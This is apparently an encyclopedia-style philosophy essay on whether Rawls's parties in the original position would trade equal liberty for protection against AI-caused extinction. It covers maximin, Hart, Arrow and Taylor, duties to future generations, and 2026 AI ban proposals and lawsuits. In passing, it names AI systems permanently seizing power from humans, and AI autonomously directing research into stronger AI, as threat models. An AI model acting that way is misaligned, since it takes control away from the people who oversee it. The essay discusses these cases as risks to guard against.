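# Maximin reasoning in the original position applied to existential risk from AI

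## The question, and the parts of Rawls's theory it uses

The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place each of them would hold in it. He called this the original position. He argued that these people would guard against the worst that could happen to them, which is maximin reasoning, and that this is part of why they would put equal basic liberties ahead of economic gain. Rawls did not consider the possibility that unsafe AI might end humanity. Given that risk, would people in the original position still put equal liberty first, or would they give up some of it to make catastrophe less likely?

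Rawls never wrote about existential risk, so any answer has to be worked out from his method and principles. That answer depends on how much of the method still works when one possible outcome is that nobody is left.

### The original position and the two principles

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) proposed an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total or average well-being. He thought utilitarianism was a weak foundation for basic rights because it makes them depend on a calculation of benefits. His alternative revives the idea of a social contract. The contract is hypothetical, and it carries weight only because the imagined conditions of agreement are fair.

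He called those imagined conditions the original position. The choosers, or parties, act as trustees for the citizens who will live under the principles. What Rawls called the veil of ignorance keeps them from knowing those citizens' social place, talents or values, or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and how societies work. Because no party knows whom a principle would favour, none can tailor it to their own advantage. But parties who do not know what their citizens value need some other basis for preferring one principle to another, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains. Rawls therefore stipulated that they want "primary goods", things useful to almost anyone: rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. They feel neither benevolence nor envy towards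 each other, and they choose from a list of known theories instead of inventing new ones.

Rawls argued that the parties in the original position would pick two principles. Pomona College's course notes, *The Argument for Rawls's Principles* (2024), reproduce his final wording. Under the first principle, each person has an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone else can have too. These liberties include voting and standing for office, free speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, protection against arbitrary arrest, ownership of personal property and freedom of the person. The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Philosophers call this last requirement the difference principle.

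The first principle has lexical priority over the second, as in dictionary order, where "ABC" comes before "BBBCCC" however many extra Bs and Cs the second string has (the example is from the Pomona College notes). No amount of economic gain can justify a loss of basic liberty. A society may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty. A less extensive liberty must strengthen the whole system of liberty that everyone shares, and a less than equal liberty must be acceptable to the people who have less of it. The priority holds only under reasonably favourable conditions. A society that cannot yet establish the basic liberties effectively may limit them as far as it must to reach the point where everyone can enjoy them.

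It is unclear how this rule applies to restricting liberty to avert extinction. Averting extinction is hardly an economic gain of the kind Rawls refused to exchange for liberty. Such a restriction is not obviously "for the sake of liberty" either, although someone could try to stretch the phrase to cover it, since dead people have no liberties.

### Maximin

Maximin is a rule for choosing when the result depends on circumstances the chooser cannot foresee. The chooser compares the worst possible outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is best. The name comes from *maximum minimorum*, the greatest of the minima. In section 26 of his book, Rawls illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars, for three possible decisions under three possible circumstances. The decision does not affect which circumstance holds.

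| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Decision 1 could lose seven hundred dollars and decision 2 eight hundred. Decision 3 gains at least five hundred whatever happens, so maximin selects it. (At least one electronic copy of the revised edition prints the first entry for decision 3 as −5. Rawls's comment that the worst result is a gain of five hundred dollars shows that it should be 5, and decision 3 wins with either figure.)

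Maximin does not depend on probabilities. If circumstance 3 had a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each, decision 2 would bring in $1,110 on average and decision 3 only $750, yet someone following maximin would still choose decision 3. Rawls gave a more extreme example himself. One option pays either 0 or some number n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. The second option always has a slightly better worst case, so when n is a million, someone following maximin gives up a chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls granted that, as n grows, following the rule becomes irrational at some point.

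Rawls recommended maximin only for some choices. He thought it plausible when the chooser cannot estimate probabilities, cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes one could hardly accept. He believed the original position has these three features to a very high degree. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed, arguing in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (1975) that the parties should maximise expected utility instead. Rawls said only that it was useful, as a device, to think of his two principles as the maximin solution to the problem of social justice. They are the principles a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign that person a place. The parties choose as cautiously as if there were such an enemy, though they do not believe there is one.

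People often use the word "maximin" for the difference principle too, which is also called the "Maximin Equity Criterion", as Gustafsson notes in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*. The difference principle compares people with one another and gives priority to whoever is worst off, whereas maximin in the sense of Rawls's table compares the possible outcomes of a choice. Each can apply where the other doesn't help. If a government knows exactly what every citizen will earn under two tax schemes, there is no uncertainty for the choice rule to address, but the difference principle still favours the scheme under which the poorest earn more. If villagers must decide whether to build below a dam that might burst and drown them all, no villager would fare worse than another, so a principle of distribution gives them little help. Under the choice rule, they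 would build somewhere else.

Human extinction resembles the dam. Someone can reject the difference principle as a rule for distributing income and still think maximin is the right way to choose when extinction is a possible outcome, or the reverse.

### Existential catastrophe, and two attempts to prevent it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or despotism from which humanity could never recover. Its permanence distinguishes it from other disasters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, make a similar distinction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They judge that humanity could probably survive the harms people might do with AI as a tool, including economic upheaval, war, engineered pathogens and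 police-state oppression. They distinguish these harms from AI systems permanently taking power away from humans, which they think would plausibly end in extinction. But a despotism run by humans is also an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever undo it, and this matters for any plan to increase safety by concentrating power.

People are already asking governments and courts to restrict AI on these grounds. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms.

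The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which gives an idea of what such a ban would involve. States would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps by which engineers measure computation. That is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Owners of any chip cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to keep it in a facility under international monitoring. A new agency would sort research on frontier algorithms and AI chips into controlled and banned kinds. Signatory states could not fund, teach or publish the banned kind, and they would penalise people who pursued it. Inspectors might also monitor the employment and whereabouts of researchers who used to work in restricted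 fields. If a country pressed ahead regardless, signatories might have to use military force, according to a companion page on the same site, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*

Not all of these measures restrict a basic liberty. Rawls protected personal property but denied that his theory includes any natural right to own the means of production, so the first principle probably doesn't cover a rule about where a company may keep its chips. A ban on teaching or publishing an algorithm comes much closer to restricting freedom of speech and thought. Surveillance of individual researchers raises questions about the freedom of the person.

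The length of the delay also matters. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He argues that a long delay often does more harm than good for people now alive, since about 170,000 people die every day and aligned superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would last until developers can proceed safely, possibly for decades. They concede that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think it creates less of that risk than the present course does.

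On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They want an injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than the companies' best at the date of filing. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they also want the court to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) relies on the defendants' own warnings, including an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

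Florida had already made a narrower request in September, when it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Neither request would take away any citizen's vote. The California injunction would bind five groups of companies, which can contest it in open court.

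### The working case

The treaty and the lawsuit each mix several kinds of restriction, so they are awkward test cases for a theory of liberty. A simpler case has three options.

Option 1 is full equal liberty with ordinary safety regulation. Everyone keeps every basic liberty, elected legislatures write the rules, and regulators handle AI much as they handle aircraft or medicines. US federal regulation falls short of even this. Swenson notes that Congress has not regulated AI. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that calls for companies to commission outside safety checks, but it has no mandatory timeline or penalties, according to EconoTimes.

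Option 2 places temporary, reviewable limits on some AI research and computing. A legislature forbids certain training runs, and perhaps the publication of certain results, for a fixed term. Courts can strike down the limits, which lapse unless the legislature renews them. Everyone can still vote and campaign for repeal. The California injunction would be similar to this option but milder. The Yudkowsky–Soares treaty is similar but severe, and without an end date it is not temporary.

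Option 3 is rule by a safety authority that governs to prevent catastrophe. Citizens can neither choose nor dismiss its members, who have no set date to step down. This goes well beyond the treaty, whose agency would answer to member states and whose director could act alone to change the technical limits for only thirty days. The case includes Option 3 because someone who considered only extinction might choose it.

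Read strictly, the priority of liberty permits Option 1 and counts heavily against Option 3, which abolishes equal political liberty. It permits Option 2 only if the option's limits restrict no basic liberty or protect the whole system of liberties. Maximin might favour a different option. A chooser using it compares the worst outcome of each option, and the worst outcome under an unelected authority that never steps down is also very bad.

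## How much of the priority of liberty rests on maximin

Suppose the parties rank liberty first only because losing it is the worst thing that could happen to them. Then anything worse would change the ranking, and extinction is an obvious candidate. The parties would judge Options 1, 2 and 3 by how badly each could end, and they would take the option with the best worst case even if it abolished elections. But if they have other reasons for ranking liberty first, showing that some outcome is worse would not be enough to change the ranking. One would also have to show that avoiding that outcome outweighs those reasons.

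In 1971 Rawls's case for the priority of liberty relied heavily on the parties' refusal to gamble. Critics persuaded him that he had not established the priority, and from 1981 he defended it mainly through a view of what citizens are.

### The argument of 1971

Rawls scattered the argument through *A Theory of Justice*. The political theorist Robert Taylor collects most of the relevant passages, as they stand in the revised edition, in *The Priority of Liberty* (2014). One part of the argument concerns liberty of conscience, the freedom to hold and act on one's religious, moral and philosophical convictions. Another part, which comes near the end of the original edition, concerns wealth. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

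1. Citizens may have religious, moral or philosophical commitments that they cannot put in jeopardy unless there is no alternative.
2. The veil of ignorance hides from the parties what these commitments are and whether most people share them.
3. Under any principle weaker than equal liberty of conscience, a dominant group could suppress the commitments of everyone else.
4. Parties who accepted such a principle, in the hope of belonging to the dominant group, would be gambling with commitments that nobody who takes them seriously would gamble with.
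5. So the parties choose equal liberty of conscience. Similar reasoning applies to the other basic liberties, though not always with the same force.
6. As a society grows richer, further economic gains matter less and less to people compared with their interest in liberty.
7. So beyond a certain level of wealth, nobody would accept less liberty in return for being better off, and liberty takes lexical priority.

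Rawls's reasoning about liberty of conscience closely resembles maximin. For example, nine-tenths of a population might belong to an established church and get public money for their schools, while the remaining tenth are forbidden to worship in public. Someone with an equal chance of being any citizen might like those odds. Rawls's parties do not know the odds, and he wrote that they "cannot take chances with their liberty" by letting a dominant doctrine persecute the others. They consider what would happen to the persecuted tenth and choose the principle that rules out that treatment.

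Rawls qualifies his premise with the words "unless there is no alternative." In his example there is an alternative, because equal liberty of conscience protects every believer without requiring anyone to give up their faith. If every available option put people's deepest commitments at some risk, the parties could not use his premise to decide which risk to accept.

The claim about wealth concerns how much people value one thing compared with another, not worst cases. If additional wealth could add at most five units to the value of someone's life, and losing the vote would take away ten, no amount of money would make up for losing the vote. But a small restriction that took away one unit would still be worth accepting for wealth that added two. Diminishing returns can therefore give liberty great weight against wealth, but they cannot give it lexical priority, which rules out even small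 exchanges.

### Hart's and Arrow's objections

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, doubted that cautious people would all choose the priority of liberty. In *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973), he compared the worst position someone could end up in under this rule with the worst position without it. Without the rule, a society might surrender some political liberties to become richer. The worst-placed person would be someone who badly wants to use the lost liberties and cares nothing for the extra wealth. With the rule, the worst-placed person might live at the bottom of a society only just prosperous enough for the rule to apply, and would gladly give up political liberties to be less poor.

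Which of these positions is worse depends on a person's temperament and desires, which the parties do not know behind the veil. Under maximin they should avoid the worse position, but they cannot tell which one that is. So on Hart's account, maximin does not lead them to choose the priority of liberty.

Hart suspected that Rawls had settled the matter by quietly giving the parties an ideal of his own. *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls 1981) later summarised the charge, describing the ideal as that of a public-spirited citizen who prizes political activity and service to others too highly to give up the opportunity for them in return for "mere material good and contentment". Hart agreed that this was one of the main ideals of liberalism. But Rawls had presented the priority of liberty as something that any rational, self-interested person would want, and plenty of rational people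 don't care much for politics.

The objection is weaker against liberty of conscience. In a society that already meets basic needs, many believers would find it worse to abandon their religion than to stay relatively poor, and each party has to allow for the possibility of representing such a believer. The objection is strongest against the political liberties, which Option 3 would abolish.

The economist Kenneth Arrow raised different doubts in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). He observed that the key step is the claim that everyone, past a certain level of wealth, prefers more liberty to any amount of other goods. Arrow called this "clearly an empirical judgment" and left readers to decide how far to rely on it.

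He also pointed out that if the claim were true, utilitarians could use it too. If each person puts liberty first, then a society that maximises total satisfaction will also put liberty first, securing the greatest sum of liberty before it maximises everything else. So the premise does little to separate Rawls from the utilitarians he was attacking. They would still differ somewhat, because the sum of liberty might be greatest when a few people have less of it, and Rawls's first principle forbids that inequality.

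Arrow read Rawls as applying maximin separately, first to liberty and then to lower-ranked goods such as income. On this reading, maximin governs how society distributes each good but does not explain why liberty ranks above income, so the ranking needs a separate defence. If Arrow is right, the priority of liberty never rested on maximin, even in 1971, and the argument about wealth that was supposed to support it is weak.

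### Rawls's repair: the two moral powers

Rawls conceded much of this in his 1981 lecture, published in a longer version the following year. He wrote that Hart was "quite rightly unconvinced" by his grounds for the priority. In the final footnote he withdrew the claim that liberty carries more weight as wealth grows. That claim treats liberty and wealth as interests that people trade off at the margin, whereas he wanted a hierarchy in which some interests come before others.

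The lecture starts from a conception of citizens as free and equal persons who can cooperate with one another over a complete life because they have two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and the willingness to act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what makes a life worthwhile. The basic liberties are the social conditions people need to develop and use these powers. When liberties conflict, those more essential to developing and using the powers count for more.

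Rawls did not want society to maximise anything here, not even the use of the moral powers. He wrote that it would be "madness" to multiply the occasions that call for just action so that people could perform more just actions. He therefore changed the wording of the first principle from "the most extensive total system" of liberties to "a fully adequate scheme".

Rawls gave several grounds on which the parties would choose such a scheme. He again began with liberty of conscience, and the parties still "cannot take chances" with it, but he gave a different reason. People regard their religious or moral convictions as non-negotiable, and someone who would gamble with them does not understand what a conviction is. Rawls admitted that this is not, strictly speaking, an argument. He thought the discussion had reached an impasse if an opponent insists that every human interest can be exchanged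 for some amount of any other.

The next grounds concern people's ability to change their minds. Nobody can be sure that their present way of life is the best one for them, so they need the freedom to examine it, make mistakes and revise it. Some people also want to choose their ends by their own reasoning instead of taking them from their society, and for them using this ability is part of a good life. Neither point depends on a chance of persecution. A citizen certain to belong to the religious majority would still have a reason to want freedom of conscience, because they might later lose their faith.

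The remaining grounds concern the sense of justice. Everyone benefits more from a society that is stable because citizens can rely on one another to act justly than from one held together by severe punishments. Rawls believed that his two principles produce this stability by openly guaranteeing equal liberties, and that the guarantee also supports citizens' self-respect. He added that people with different talents can achieve more together than any of them could alone, as in an orchestra, where each musician masters one instrument and everyone shares in the music. He thought a whole society can work this way only if its citizens recognise one another as equals.

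Rawls connected the right to vote and hold office with the sense of justice, since citizens use that sense to judge their institutions and laws. But he allowed that political liberties have a smaller place in most people's lives than freedom of conscience, and that their role is "perhaps largely instrumental in preserving the other liberties". He thought this role was enough to count them as basic.

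Rawls also answered Hart this way. He agreed that a liberal conception of the person lies behind the priority, but denied that this person is the politically active citizen, since a life of politics is only one conception of the good among many. The conception enters through the conditions under which the parties choose and the list of goods they seek for those they represent, not as an ideal the parties hold themselves. This reply removes the problem about temperament, because parties who are responsible for protecting citizens' moral powers need not know whether those citizens would enjoy voting. But it makes the priority depend on accepting Rawls's conception of citizens, so he could no longer justify it to just anyone who is rational and self-interested.

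The priority of liberty gives basic liberties absolute weight against reasons of "public good", by which Rawls meant good in the utilitarian sense, such as the satisfaction of people's desires and interests. A government at war could not justify a discriminatory draft on the grounds that it was the least disadvantageous way to raise an army. A majority may not vote away a basic liberty, however large and lasting the majority is, so voters' approval would not make Option 3 just. The law may regulate a liberty so that everyone can use it, as rules of order do in a debate, but it may not forbid people to argue for a political doctrine. None of these examples concerns survival, however. In the wartime case, the unjust draft is only the most convenient one, and the country could raise its army another way.

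### What maximin does in the later theory

Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, reorganised the case for his principles into two comparisons. The first sets the two principles against average utility, the version of utilitarianism that maximises average well-being. In the second, both sides include equal liberty and fair opportunity, and the only question is whether the difference principle is a better rule for economic inequality than average utility combined with a guaranteed social minimum. Rawls used maximin only in the first comparison, which concerns liberty. He considered it a serious fault that he had earlier failed to explain that the difference principle does not depend on maximin.

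The argument for liberty starts from the worst position under the two principles, which is that of the least advantaged people in a society that fully satisfies those principles. They still have all the basic liberties and an adequate share of other goods. Rawls thought this a highly satisfactory position and called it the "guaranteeable level". Average utility offers no such guarantee, because it might require a society to limit the religious or political freedom of a small, weak minority whenever the majority gained enough from doing so. Parties who chose it would be risking citizens' basic liberties for more wealth when they could have secured a good life for everyone, which they may not do as trustees.

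Rawls put this as a maximin argument, but he regarded the rule only as a useful device that the parties did not have to use. It was useful because looking at the worst outcomes makes people ask which of their interests are fundamental. He answered the objection that the parties are obsessively afraid of uncertainty by saying that they have no special psychology and are cautious because they are responsible for other people's fundamental interests.

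On this account, the parties are cautious because what they are protecting is so important. Rawls made the same point in reply to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who had asked whether the argument was utilitarian. A utilitarian might picture everyone's well-being as a curve that drops steeply below the guaranteed level and is nearly flat above it. Anyone with such a curve would refuse to risk liberty for wealth, even without using maximin. Rawls was willing to use the curve but denied that this made him a utilitarian, because he had based it on the needs of free and equal citizens and not on what people happen to prefer.

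His diagram shows how little he had extinction in mind. The horizontal axis ranks kinds of society, all under reasonably favourable conditions, by how well they satisfy the two principles. Every point on the axis represents an existing society, so extinction has no place on it and the curve gives no value for it. Anyone extending the argument to AI has to add that outcome and decide how bad it is for the citizens whom the parties represent.

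Rawls also qualified the refusal to gamble, much as he had in 1971. Citizens would never put their basic liberties in jeopardy "so long as there was a readily available and satisfactory alternative". He acknowledged that people sometimes cannot avoid putting those liberties in jeopardy, and thought only that they can avoid it in the original position, where his two principles are on offer. If every way of dealing with AI threatened the basic liberties, either by restricting them or by risking everyone's death, the argument would no longer apply in this form. He suggested testing the priority of liberty by searching for counterexamples, and said it would be reasonable so far if a careful search found none. A choice between restricting a basic liberty and extinction seems the most obvious possible counterexample to examine.

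Rawls also gave an argument for equal liberty that does not depend on any gamble. People in a free society disagree deeply about religion and morality. If their rights depend on a calculation of social benefits, each group has to worry that the next calculation will go against it, and may hope to win a better position later. Fixing the basic liberties "once and for all" takes them off the political agenda. Calculations of average utility are also speculative and hard to check, so people who stand to lose by them have reason to be suspicious. They would have the same reason to be suspicious of a safety authority that took away a liberty based on its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The estimate might be right, but the people who lost the liberty would have little means of checking it.

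### Taylor's hierarchy of interests

Rawls's later grounds explain why liberty is very important, but Taylor argues that this importance does not by itself justify lexical priority. He calls it the "inference fallacy" to suppose that because a liberty serves a highly important interest, no one may ever trade away any of it. A person might care deeply about examining their beliefs and still accept a slight limit on doing so in return for something else they care about. Taylor thinks the argument from conscience works best as a claim about strains of commitment, meaning that people could not keep an agreement that exposed them to persecution. In that form, it supports religious freedom strongly and freedom of speech much less.

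Taylor argues that the liberties can be shown to have lexical priority only by showing that the interest they serve has it. He finds the beginnings of such an argument in *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls wrote that free persons have a "highest-order interest" in how institutions shape all their other interests. They do not regard themselves as bound forever to their present aims, and they put their freedom to revise those aims ahead of acquiring the means to pursue them. If people rank these interests in that order, the parties will rank basic liberties above income for the same reason.

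Taylor thinks that Rawls left this argument unfinished, and he completes it with ideas from Kant. When people form and revise a plan of life, they start with the desires they already have, then cultivate some and weed out others. Someone who never does this remains what natural and social accidents have made them. Taylor argues that this power of self-direction is so central to being a free person that no one should sacrifice it for any lesser interest.

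The argument protects some basic liberties more strongly than others. Freedom of speech, thought and conscience support self-direction directly, and Taylor thinks that nothing could make up for restrictions on what people may discuss. Other liberties support it indirectly, by giving people a safe space in which to think, and he allows some trade-offs with these. For example, a government that saved money by slightly weakening protections against arbitrary arrest might make up for it by spending more on public media. But nothing could make up for the loss of a basic minimum of physical security, because people who live under a constant threat of violent death cannot freely plan their lives.

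The priority of liberty applies only under reasonably favourable conditions, which Taylor takes to include enough wealth for citizens to form meaningful plans of life. In a poorer society, insisting on a liberty would "fetishize the basic liberties" if setting it aside were the best way to advance the interest it serves. This reasoning also bears on extinction. Dead people cannot form or revise a plan of life, so a measure that actually prevented extinction would protect the interest Taylor ranks highest.

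The political liberties are the weak point of the hierarchy. Taylor concedes that people do not need the vote to form and revise their aims. For those who care about politics, voting is a means of pursuing one particular aim. One could still defend the vote as a way to protect the other liberties, since it lets citizens remove rulers who abuse them, but he finds this defence weak. Suppose that each election gave the vote to a random tenth of the population. Politicians would still face an electorate with much the same interests, so speech and conscience might be just as safe, and everyone else would save the time they spend on voting. The argument from protection would therefore have to permit denying the vote to nine citizens in ten at each election.

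Option 3 goes much further than this lottery, since nobody could remove the safety authority. The argument from protection therefore still counts against it, but only as a prediction that unaccountable rulers will abuse people's other liberties. If someone designed an authority that could be trusted to leave speech and conscience alone, the prediction would fail, and so would this defence of the vote.

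Taylor suggests a better defence, which is that citizens need political liberty to develop and express their sense of justice, the other moral power. They exercise it in public life by making laws together or choosing the people who make them. Option 3 would then directly injure every citizen, however well the authority governed. Taylor acknowledges that this defence changes Rawls's theory. Rawls gave the political and civil liberties equal weight, but he also let the demands of justice limit each person's pursuit of their own good. If political liberty belongs with the sense of justice, it should arguably rank above some of the civil liberties.

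### What would remain without maximin

If the parties gave up maximin, the argument from conscience would be weakened most. It would still persuade people who regard their convictions as non-negotiable. But a party who treated religious freedom as one interest among many could weigh the chance of belonging to a minority against the benefits of belonging to the majority, and Rawls's 1971 argument would give them no reason not to. His case against average utility could no longer be made as he presented it, though anyone who accepted his view of citizens' fundamental interests could still reach the same conclusion. The argument from wealth never used maximin, but Rawls had already withdrawn it.

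Without maximin, the priority of liberty would still have support from the grounds based on the two moral powers, the argument that settled rights make a divided society more stable, and Taylor's hierarchy of interests. None of these depends on assuming the worst, so maximin alone cannot overturn the priority of liberty. Proving that extinction is worse than any loss of liberty would show that a maximin chooser would try to avoid extinction, but not that the parties would stop ranking liberty first.

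Extinction also threatens the priority of liberty in a more serious way, because the moral powers belong to living people and only a society that continues can be stable. The priority forbids a government to trade a higher interest for a lower one, such as freedom of conscience for income. A restriction that prevented extinction would not be such a trade, because it would protect the same powers that the liberties exist to protect. The case for such a restriction does not need maximin, but it needs evidence that the restriction would work and that a milder one would not. Option 3 would require justifying the loss of the vote. These arguments support the priority of the vote less well than that of any other basic liberty, unless Taylor is right to tie the vote to the sense of justice.

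## Whom the parties represent and what they know about extinction

The parties want to protect the moral powers of the people they represent, so how much extinction matters to them depends on who those people are. If they represented everyone who might ever live, extinction would deprive so many people of existence that almost any loss of liberty would seem small by comparison. If they represent only people who do live at some time, extinction cuts short the lives of one generation. Rawls also allowed the parties only well-established general facts, so if the danger from AI is not among them, they may have to choose without considering it. Whom the parties represent or what they know could therefore decide between Options 1, 2 and 3 before they apply maximin or any other rule.

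### Choosing for an unknown generation

Rawls's parties know that they all belong to the same generation, but the veil hides which one. He called this the "present time of entry" interpretation, and he thought that a gathering of everyone who will ever live, or who could ever live, would be too fantastic to guide intuition. *Justice and Future Generations* finds the restriction to one generation somewhat arbitrary, since a single chooser behind the veil would do at least as well as an assembly. But the number of choosers makes little difference, because each must be able to live with the principles "whatever generation they turn out to belong to", a phrase of Rawls's that *Environmental Ethics* quotes.

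The stipulation creates a puzzle about saving. Suppose each generation can either use up everything it has or put aside a tenth for schools, roads and courts that its successors will use. Parties who all belong to the same generation gain nothing by agreeing to save, because their ancestors have already saved or failed to save. In *The good news about just saving*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen quotes Rawls's admission that the parties have no reason to save "unless they care, at least for their immediate successors". The puzzle arises because later generations cannot repay earlier ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains, people who never live at the same time cannot cooperate or exchange anything.

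In 1971 Rawls solved the puzzle by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. He later preferred to require that the parties choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Anyone who would like to have inherited schools and courts must then agree to pass them on. Rawls called the principle they would choose the just savings principle. Each generation contributes a fair share towards just institutions and the wealth those institutions need, and once these are secure it only has to maintain them. *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* defends an idea similar to Rawls's later condition, that the original position can model a mutual relationship between generations even though none exists in the real world.

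In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, the philosophers Porter and Gibbons extend the rule to existential risk as part of an argument that the parties have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. They note that Rawls seems to have expected later generations to be better off than earlier ones, so he never asked what a generation owes to successors who might inherit a disaster. They argue that no generation would want to face a high risk of catastrophe because its predecessors were negligent, and that each generation therefore has some duty to reduce such risks for the next.

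This duty has limits. Suppose one generation could build a powerful AI system at once or spend thirty years making it safe. Members of a later generation would want the builders to have waited, but a party might instead represent someone who dies during the wait from a disease the system could have cured. Not knowing whom they represent, the parties would agree to a fair share of precaution, much as they agree to a fair share of saving. Porter and Gibbons ask only that each generation do what it reasonably can. The temporary limits in Option 2 might be such a share, though the generation rule doesn't determine how long they should last.

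### Whether extinction is a position anyone can occupy

A party can imagine belonging to a generation that is poor because earlier ones saved nothing, but extinction leaves no later generation to belong to, so the comparison with saving fails here. If there could be six generations and the fourth builds an AI system that kills everyone, a party might represent someone in any of the first four, but the fifth and sixth have no members to represent. The worst position is that of someone killed in the fourth generation, perhaps a young child. The parties have a strong reason to fear the disaster because they might represent that child, whose early death takes away every liberty as well.

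Suppose the system kills 99% of the fourth generation, and the survivors' descendants recover. Someone killed in this disaster loses as much as someone killed in an extinction. Parties who look only at what the victims lose therefore have no reason to think extinction worse. Many people would say it is much worse, because the fifth and sixth generations would never live.

Philosophers who write about extinction distinguish *going extinct*, the process in which people suffer and die early, from *being extinct*, the state afterwards in which nobody exists. Some hold that extinction is bad only because of the process, so it would not be bad if humanity ended peacefully because everyone had freely decided not to have children. Others think that the state is a further loss, perhaps a far greater one than the deaths, because it rules out all the happiness, knowledge and art of later people. A few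 think it would be better if nobody existed, though most of these condemn killing anyone to bring that about. Nearly all would agree that it would be terrible if an AI system killed everyone, but they would disagree about how much worse this would be than a disaster with a few survivors.

Parties who represent people living at some time can count all the harm of going extinct, but they can count being extinct only so far as it matters to those people. It matters to many of them. Someone restoring a cathedral, or working on a disease that will take a century to cure, expects others to carry on the work. The parties don't know whether the citizens they represent have such projects, but they know that many people do, and that these projects lose much of their point if nobody comes afterwards. This gives the parties a reason to prefer a disaster with survivors to one without, though a weaker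 reason than the number of future people might suggest.

*Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) reports a conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, or about 10,000 for every person alive today. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority, use such figures to argue that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is very valuable. The parties cannot argue this way, because people who are never born have no place behind the veil. Giving them a place would create another problem, because never existing might then be the worst position. In that case, the parties would have to favour principles that brought as many people as possible into existence, even if this made everyone's life much poorer.

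### The non-identity problem

Later generations who do live raise a different difficulty, the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A thirty-year limit on AI research would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so it would change who is born. A woman born in 2080 into a world that her predecessors' haste has made dangerous would probably never have existed if they had been more careful. As long as her life is worth living, it is hard to see how their haste made her worse off.

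Barrett and Schmidt describe several replies. One, which many political philosophers accept, is that people at least have a duty not to bring others into existence in conditions below some acceptable threshold, or where their rights will be violated. Another is that the duty concerns whoever will be alive in 2080, regardless of which individuals they turn out to be.

Porter and Gibbons base their own reply on Rawls's view of society as a system of cooperation that continues from one generation to the next. Generations have duties to each other as partners in that system, and a generation that passes on a growing risk of catastrophe isn't doing its part. The woman born in 2080 can complain that her predecessors broke the terms of cooperation, even though she would not exist if they had kept them. This fits the generation rule well, since the parties decide what they would want earlier generations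 to have done, and they do so without knowing who any of those people are.

The reply works for a generation that inherits a danger, but less well for one that never exists. A person has to exist to be a partner, and Barrett and Schmidt ask to whom anyone has acted unjustly "if none come to exist". They consider whether there might also be a duty to promote justice that is owed to no one in particular. Rawls thought people have a natural duty to support just institutions. But a duty merely to prevent injustice would seem to favour extinction, because there can be no injustice without people. A duty to produce as much justice as possible might require creating ever larger populations.

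Porter and Gibbons can leave this unresolved, because they also argue from the interests of a single generation. A catastrophe could kill the people the parties represent, so the parties have reason to guard against it whatever they think about the unborn. Barrett and Schmidt cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who conclude that most measures to reduce existential risk would be high priorities even if only people alive today mattered. Parties who don't count future people can therefore take extinction very seriously, but they have less reason than a longtermist to accept a severe loss of liberty for a tiny reduction in risk.

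### Whether safety from extinction is a basic need

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls mentioned a principle that could have lexical priority over the first principle. It would require society to meet citizens' basic needs, at least as far as this is necessary for them to understand their basic liberties and make good use of them. A starving person, for example, gets little from a right to stand for office. Porter and Gibbons argue that existential risk matters for the same reason, since a catastrophe would take away food, shelter and life.

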